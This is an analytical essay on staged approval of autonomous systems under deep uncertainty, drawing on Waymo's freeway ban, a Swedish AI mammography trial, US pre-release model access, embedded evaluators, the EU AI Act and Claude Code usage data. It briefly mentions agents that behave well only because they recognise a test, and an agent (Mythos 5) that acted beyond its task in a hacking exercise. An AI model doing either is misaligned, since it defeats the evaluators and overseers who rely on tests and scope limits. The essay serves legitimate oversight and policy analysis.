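People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on a policy. Planners face a similar problem with floods and water supplies, and have developed methods for dealing with "deep uncertainty". Uncertainty is deep when people don't know, or can't agree on, how their actions will affect the future, how likely the outcomes are, or how much each outcome matters. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation set out these methods in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003).

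Under ordinary uncertainty, a planner estimates the probabilities and chooses the policy with the best average result. Under deep uncertainty, the planner tests each policy against many possible futures, looks for the conditions in which it fails badly, and chooses one that works tolerably well in most of them. The plan can also change over time. London's flood planners, for example, monitor the sea level and will strengthen the city's defences sooner if it rises faster than expected.

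Suppose our regulator can give an agent full permission to move money, allow a staged trial with small sums, or refuse. The numbers below are invented and stand for the total benefit or harm to the public.

| Decision | If the system is sound | If it has a serious fault |
|---|---|---|
| Full permission | +100 | −900 |
| Staged trial | +90 | −50 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The trial earns slightly less than full permission if the system is sound, because the benefits arrive later. If p is the probability of a fault, the average results are

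full permission: 100(1 − p) − 900p = 100 − 1,000p

staged trial: 90(1 − p) − 50p = 90 − 140p

| Chance of a fault | Full permission | Staged trial | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 88.6 | 0 |
| 5% | 50 | 83 | 0 |
| 20% | −100 | 62 | 0 |
| 70% | −600 | −8 | 0 |

Full permission has the best average if the chance of a fault is below about 1.2%, refusal has the best average if it is above about 64%, and the trial is best in between. An optimist who puts the chance at 2% and a pessimist who puts it at 60% should therefore both choose the trial, and the regulator doesn't have to find out which of them is right. Even at 1%, where full permission is best, the trial's average is only 1.4 points lower.

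A regulator who cared only about the worst case would refuse, because refusal can never lead to an outcome worse than 0. This regulator would ignore the benefits and refuse even if the chance of a fault were one in a billion. Another rule is to minimise the largest possible regret, meaning how much better the regulator could have done by knowing the truth. The largest possible regret is 900 for full permission, 100 for refusal and 50 for the trial, so a regulator using this rule would choose the trial, without needing any probabilities.

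The result depends on the numbers, and above all on two assumptions: that the trial will reveal a fault if there is one, and that a faulty system can't do much harm during it. Suppose that the trial catches only half of all faults, and that the regulator gives full permission to every system that passes. The average loss from a faulty system is then

(0.5 × 50) + (0.5 × 900) = 475

At a 20% chance of a fault, the trial now averages 72 − 95 = −23, which is worse than refusing. The trial must catch at least 64% of faults to beat refusing at that risk. It could catch fewer if the agent recognises the trial and behaves well as a result, or if the fault appears only when agents work in teams and the trial tested them one at a time.

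The trial may also do more harm than planned, as UK AISI's hacking exercises in July showed. If a faulty system did 400 points of harm during the trial instead of 50, the average at a 20% chance of a fault would fall from 62 to −8, even if the trial caught every fault. A bank can cap how much money an agent may move, but it is harder to cap the damage from an agent that can send messages or write code on the open internet.

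Other changes favour allowing more autonomy. If the delay subtracted 60 points instead of 10, perhaps because a medical system would have saved lives in the meantime, full permission would be best up to a 6.6% chance of a fault. Refusal may also be worth less than 0. In his argument about authoritarian states, Amodei says that AI will advance even if careful countries hold back. If refusal were worth -50 points because a rival went ahead, the trial would be at least as good as refusal at any probability of a fault, as long as it still caught the faults and kept the harm small.

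## Cases in which autonomy was granted step by step

California has permitted driverless cars in stages for more than a decade. A company first tests its cars with a safety driver behind the wheel, then without one, and only then can it apply to offer a commercial service. In April 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted stricter rules, described in its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must complete 50,000 miles of testing in each phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

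A company that wants to carry passengers needs a second permit, from the California Public Utilities Commission, according to a summary by SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency. Permits for driving without a safety driver specify where and under what conditions the vehicles may operate. These rules don't require anyone to explain every decision the software makes.

California has allowed Waymo, Google's sister company, to test cars with safety drivers since 2014 and gave it a driverless testing permit in October 2018, according to the state's DMV. A later commercial permit covered parts of two counties, on roads with speed limits up to 65 mph, in weather no worse than rain and light fog. In November 2025 the DMV extended Waymo's area to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California (CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*). Waymo also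 started freeway rides that month, at first for a select group of riders (ABC11's *Waymo self-driving cars to hit Los Angeles, San Francisco Bay Area*, 2025).

The state sometimes required less reporting as the cars gained autonomy. Under the earlier rules that SFMTA summarises, a company testing cars had to report every crash and every time a car left automated mode. Those rules dropped both requirements once the company had a commercial permit, although federal regulators still collected crash reports. The 2026 rules call for company data on system failures, stalled vehicles and hard braking. They also let police issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

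Officials can also take permission away. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a former rival of Waymo, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* also lists Cruise's permit as suspended. Granting permission in stages depends on companies reporting their failures honestly, but the fear of losing a permit gives them a reason to hide those failures.

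### What the 82% figure covers

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 that average human drivers would have had in the same areas.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers seems real. The company did the calculation itself, but outsiders can check it, because the crash counts come from reports that federal regulators require, Waymo publishes the data, and its researchers have described the methods in peer-reviewed journals. One debatable step is raising the human rate to include crashes that nobody reports to the police, which Waymo estimates are 32% of those causing injury. Without this adjustment, the human rate falls to about 2.56 and the reduction shrinks from 82% to 74%. Crashes in which an airbag inflated were also 82% less common, without any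 adjustment.

The figure is also an average across cities, and the reduction in injury crashes was 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles. It combines every version of the software that has driven without a person, so it doesn't measure how safe the latest version is. Waymo has not yet driven far enough to compare deaths separately. Most importantly for what followed, the human crash rates leave out freeways, where Waymo says it had driven too few miles for a comparison.

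The same rates show how little 50,000 test miles can establish. If injury crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, a car exactly as dangerous as the average human driver has this chance of completing the test without one:

e^(−0.05 × 3.77) ≈ 83%

A car with Waymo's lower rate would have a 97% chance of passing. Almost any competent car would pass, so most of the evidence has to come from the safety case and what happens after the company gets its permit.

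### The freeway ban

Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway work zones six times in Phoenix in April 2026 and seven times in the Bay Area on a single day in May. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* that the cars went past closure signs, cones and flashing lights. According to Waymo's federal filing, the software had either prioritised avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the work zone.

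Waymo paused freeway rides in May and recalled more than 3,800 cars in June, nearly its whole US fleet, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). It was still developing a fix when it issued the recall. The cars began returning to freeways in late July, according to Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

On 5 November three Waymo cars entered another active work zone, on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from running driverless cars on any California freeway, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety. Waymo replied that the work-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo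 autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

That reply explains why the crash figures did not reveal the problem. A car that drives among construction workers without hitting anyone is not counted in them. If, hypothetically, one such entry in a hundred injured somebody, the 16 known entries would produce 0.16 injury crashes on average, too few to detect in a total of about 180, even if that total included freeways.

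The incidents also came in clusters. Waymo's cars share their software, so they can all misread a closure at the same place, whereas a human driver may well notice the cones that the previous driver missed. The average therefore understates how bad a single day could be.

The DMV restricted only the activity that had gone wrong. Waymo's cars can still carry passengers on city streets, where the company built its safety record. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, it still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so its freeway driving has in effect gone back to the first stage.

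To return to California freeways, Waymo must show that its cars notice work zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and react safely to them, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). A better average safety record could not provide evidence about these particular situations. The DMV has good reason to ask for it, because the November incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions that had followed the ones in May, according to a spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The permit system caught a dangerous fault before anyone was hurt, but the first remedy did not work, and this was discovered only through new incidents on public roads.

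### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. A trial of about 106,000 women tested whether AI could take over some of that work. Researchers randomly assigned the women to ordinary screening or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a program gave each set of images a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the images with low scores, and two read those with the highest. A radiologist still decided whether to call a woman back for more tests.

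The researchers had decided in advance that they would accept the AI group's screening as safe only if it found more than three cancers per 1,000 women. When about 80,000 women had been screened, it was finding about six, compared with five in the other group, and the radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do.

A higher detection rate doesn't prove that screening has improved, because some of the extra cancers may grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore waited to see how many women were diagnosed with cancer between screenings. Those cancers include ones the radiologists missed and ones that grew quickly after the screening.

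The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers diagnosed at screening or before the next one, compared with 73.8% for ordinary screening, without causing more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This is weak evidence that AI reduces missed cancers, but good reason to think that cutting the radiologists' work did not increase them.

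The researchers assigned women at random, so the groups differed in little except the use of AI. If using AI had been worse, the results would probably have shown it, even though nobody had explained how the program arrived at its scores.

The result applies to one program, used by Swedish radiologists in a particular way. It can't show that the program would be safe without a radiologist, since no woman in the trial was screened that way. A hospital that wanted to remove the last radiologist from the reading would need another trial. If the program began to do badly, a hospital could go back to two radiologists per reading, as long as it still employed enough of them.

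### Access to AI models before release

Governments have much less experience approving general-purpose models. In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. The order says it doesn't create a licensing requirement.

That same month the government showed that it could stop a release anyway. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to an analysis on the legal website *Lawfare*, the result was in practice a licensing system.

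The Commerce Department acted faster than California did with Waymo, but outsiders can learn much less from its actions. California's DMV named the incidents behind its ban and said what Waymo must demonstrate. In early November, *The Information* reported that the Trump administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Without that information, other developers can't tell what standard they have to meet, and the public can't tell whether the 19 days without the two models made anyone safer.

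In a month of early access, testers can find out whether a model can break into a network, but not what will happen when millions of people connect it to their own files and tools. They also may not be able to tell whether it is behaving well only because it recognises the test.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six people from METR access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

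An evaluator with this kind of access inside a company can examine how the company trained a model and how employees use it, which addresses a weakness of tests before release. METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up would have been very hard to make from outside, though Anthropic kept most of the best evidence out of the published report.

The evaluators are only partly comparable to bank examiners. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can fine or close a bank, and the bank can't dismiss the examiner. The evaluators work under agreements with the companies they assess, and although they can publish a warning, they depend on others to act on it.

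### Human oversight in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bases its strictest duties on how AI is used rather than how capable a model is. Its "high-risk" uses include choosing job applicants, deciding who gets a loan, and acting as a safety component in certain products. Developers must design these systems so that a person can oversee them effectively. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, decide not to follow that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. National authorities can order a company to correct a system or withdraw it from the market.

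These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason was that companies did not yet have the technical standards they would use to show compliance, including an agreed way to measure whether oversight was effective.

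A company could meet the design requirement and still have poor oversight. A recruiter may be able to reject the system's ranking but never do so, either because the rankings are good or because there is no time to read the applications. The Swedish trial avoided this problem by measuring what radiologists and the program achieved together. A similar test for hiring would compare the people chosen with and without the system. This is harder because employers don't find out how rejected applicants would have performed.

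### Autonomous weapons

Governments have not yet agreed what evidence to demand for autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, they agreed at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva to start developing international rules for these weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

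Until there is such an agreement, each government decides how far to trust its own weapons, subject to the existing laws of war. An army also has strong reasons to hide a weapon's failures from its enemies, and investigators may be unable to reach the site of a failure. California could act on the Route 101 incident because the cars were on a public road, but a comparable mistake in a war might never become known outside the army that made it.

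### Agents that users leave alone

Autonomy can also grow without an official decision, when people stop checking what an agent does. Anthropic measured this for its programming agent, Claude Code, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026. The agent's median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

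Experienced users also approved more actions in advance. New users let the agent carry out every action without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. On the scale of autonomy described in the last section, the experienced users had moved from approver to observer.

Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Someone who approves each step has less need to interrupt, so the higher rate may mean that experienced users watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. That could be better oversight than approving 200 actions a day, but only if the user notices a mistake before the agent does something irreversible.

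The longest stretches grew fairly steadily, without jumping with each new Anthropic model. Anthropic infers that better models are only part of the cause, and that users may also be giving the agent more ambitious work as they come to trust it. The data cover one company's product and mostly concern programming, where a user can often undo a bad change. They don't show how closely people supervise agents that send messages or make payments.

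Users who extend an agent's autonomy in this way are running a kind of staged trial, but each user sees only a few hundred sessions. If a serious failure happens once in 10,000 sessions, about 98% of users will not see it in their first 200. Their confidence would be reasonable given their own experience, but it would be almost no evidence about the risk of such a failure.

### How far general-purpose models meet the conditions

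| Case | Evidence demanded | Who can withdraw permission | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars in California | Test miles, a safety case and incident data | State regulators | Waymo lost access to freeways but not to city streets |
| Mammography in Sweden | A minimum detection rate, then a randomised comparison | The researchers during the trial, and hospitals afterwards | AI reduced the reading work, and radiologists kept the final decision |
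| New AI models in the US | Access before release, with no public standard | The Commerce Department, through export controls | Two models disappeared for 19 days |
| High-risk AI in the EU | A design that allows effective human oversight | National authorities | The Commission proposed a delay before the main duties applied |
| Autonomous weapons | Nothing agreed internationally | Each government, for its own weapons | Experts have two years to draft rules |
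| Programming agents | Nothing beyond what the user or employer asks for | The user, the employer or the developer | Experienced users approved more actions in advance |

Granting autonomy in stages worked best in the Swedish trial, where the program did one narrow job. Driving is a broader task, which the DMV narrowed by limiting where and in what conditions the cars could drive. Experience on freeways showed that success in one part of a task may not carry over to another.

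A general-purpose model has no single task for a regulator to test. The European approach partly solves this by regulating each use separately. A hospital could test a model for sorting referral letters without deciding whether the same model is safe for writing prescriptions. This works less well for agents with open access to the internet, because they can act outside their assigned task, as Mythos 5 did in its hacking exercise.

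Failures also need to be noticed. A missed cancer is usually discovered when the patient falls ill, and Swedish health records let researchers count such cases. Some of a model's failures are as easy to see, such as a program that crashes, but others are much harder. A person who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot may never connect it with what happened later, and a security flaw in code can go unnoticed for years. Regulators could require companies to report incidents, as California does, but companies can report only the failures they know about.

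General-purpose models are the furthest from meeting the condition that the system stay the same. The Swedish researchers enrolled their first participants in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and published their final results almost five years later. Developers now replace their leading models within months. Vaid's experiments showed that even an unchanged model can behave differently when its instructions change.

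A regulator could keep the system constant by approving one version of a model, with fixed instructions and tools, for one use, and requiring new tests after any substantial change. A bank might accept that for an agent that moves customers' money. But the bank would then be using an older model than its competitors elsewhere, and criminals could attack it with the newest one. Some changes, such as repairing a security flaw, can't wait for a long trial, so the regulator would need a faster test for those.
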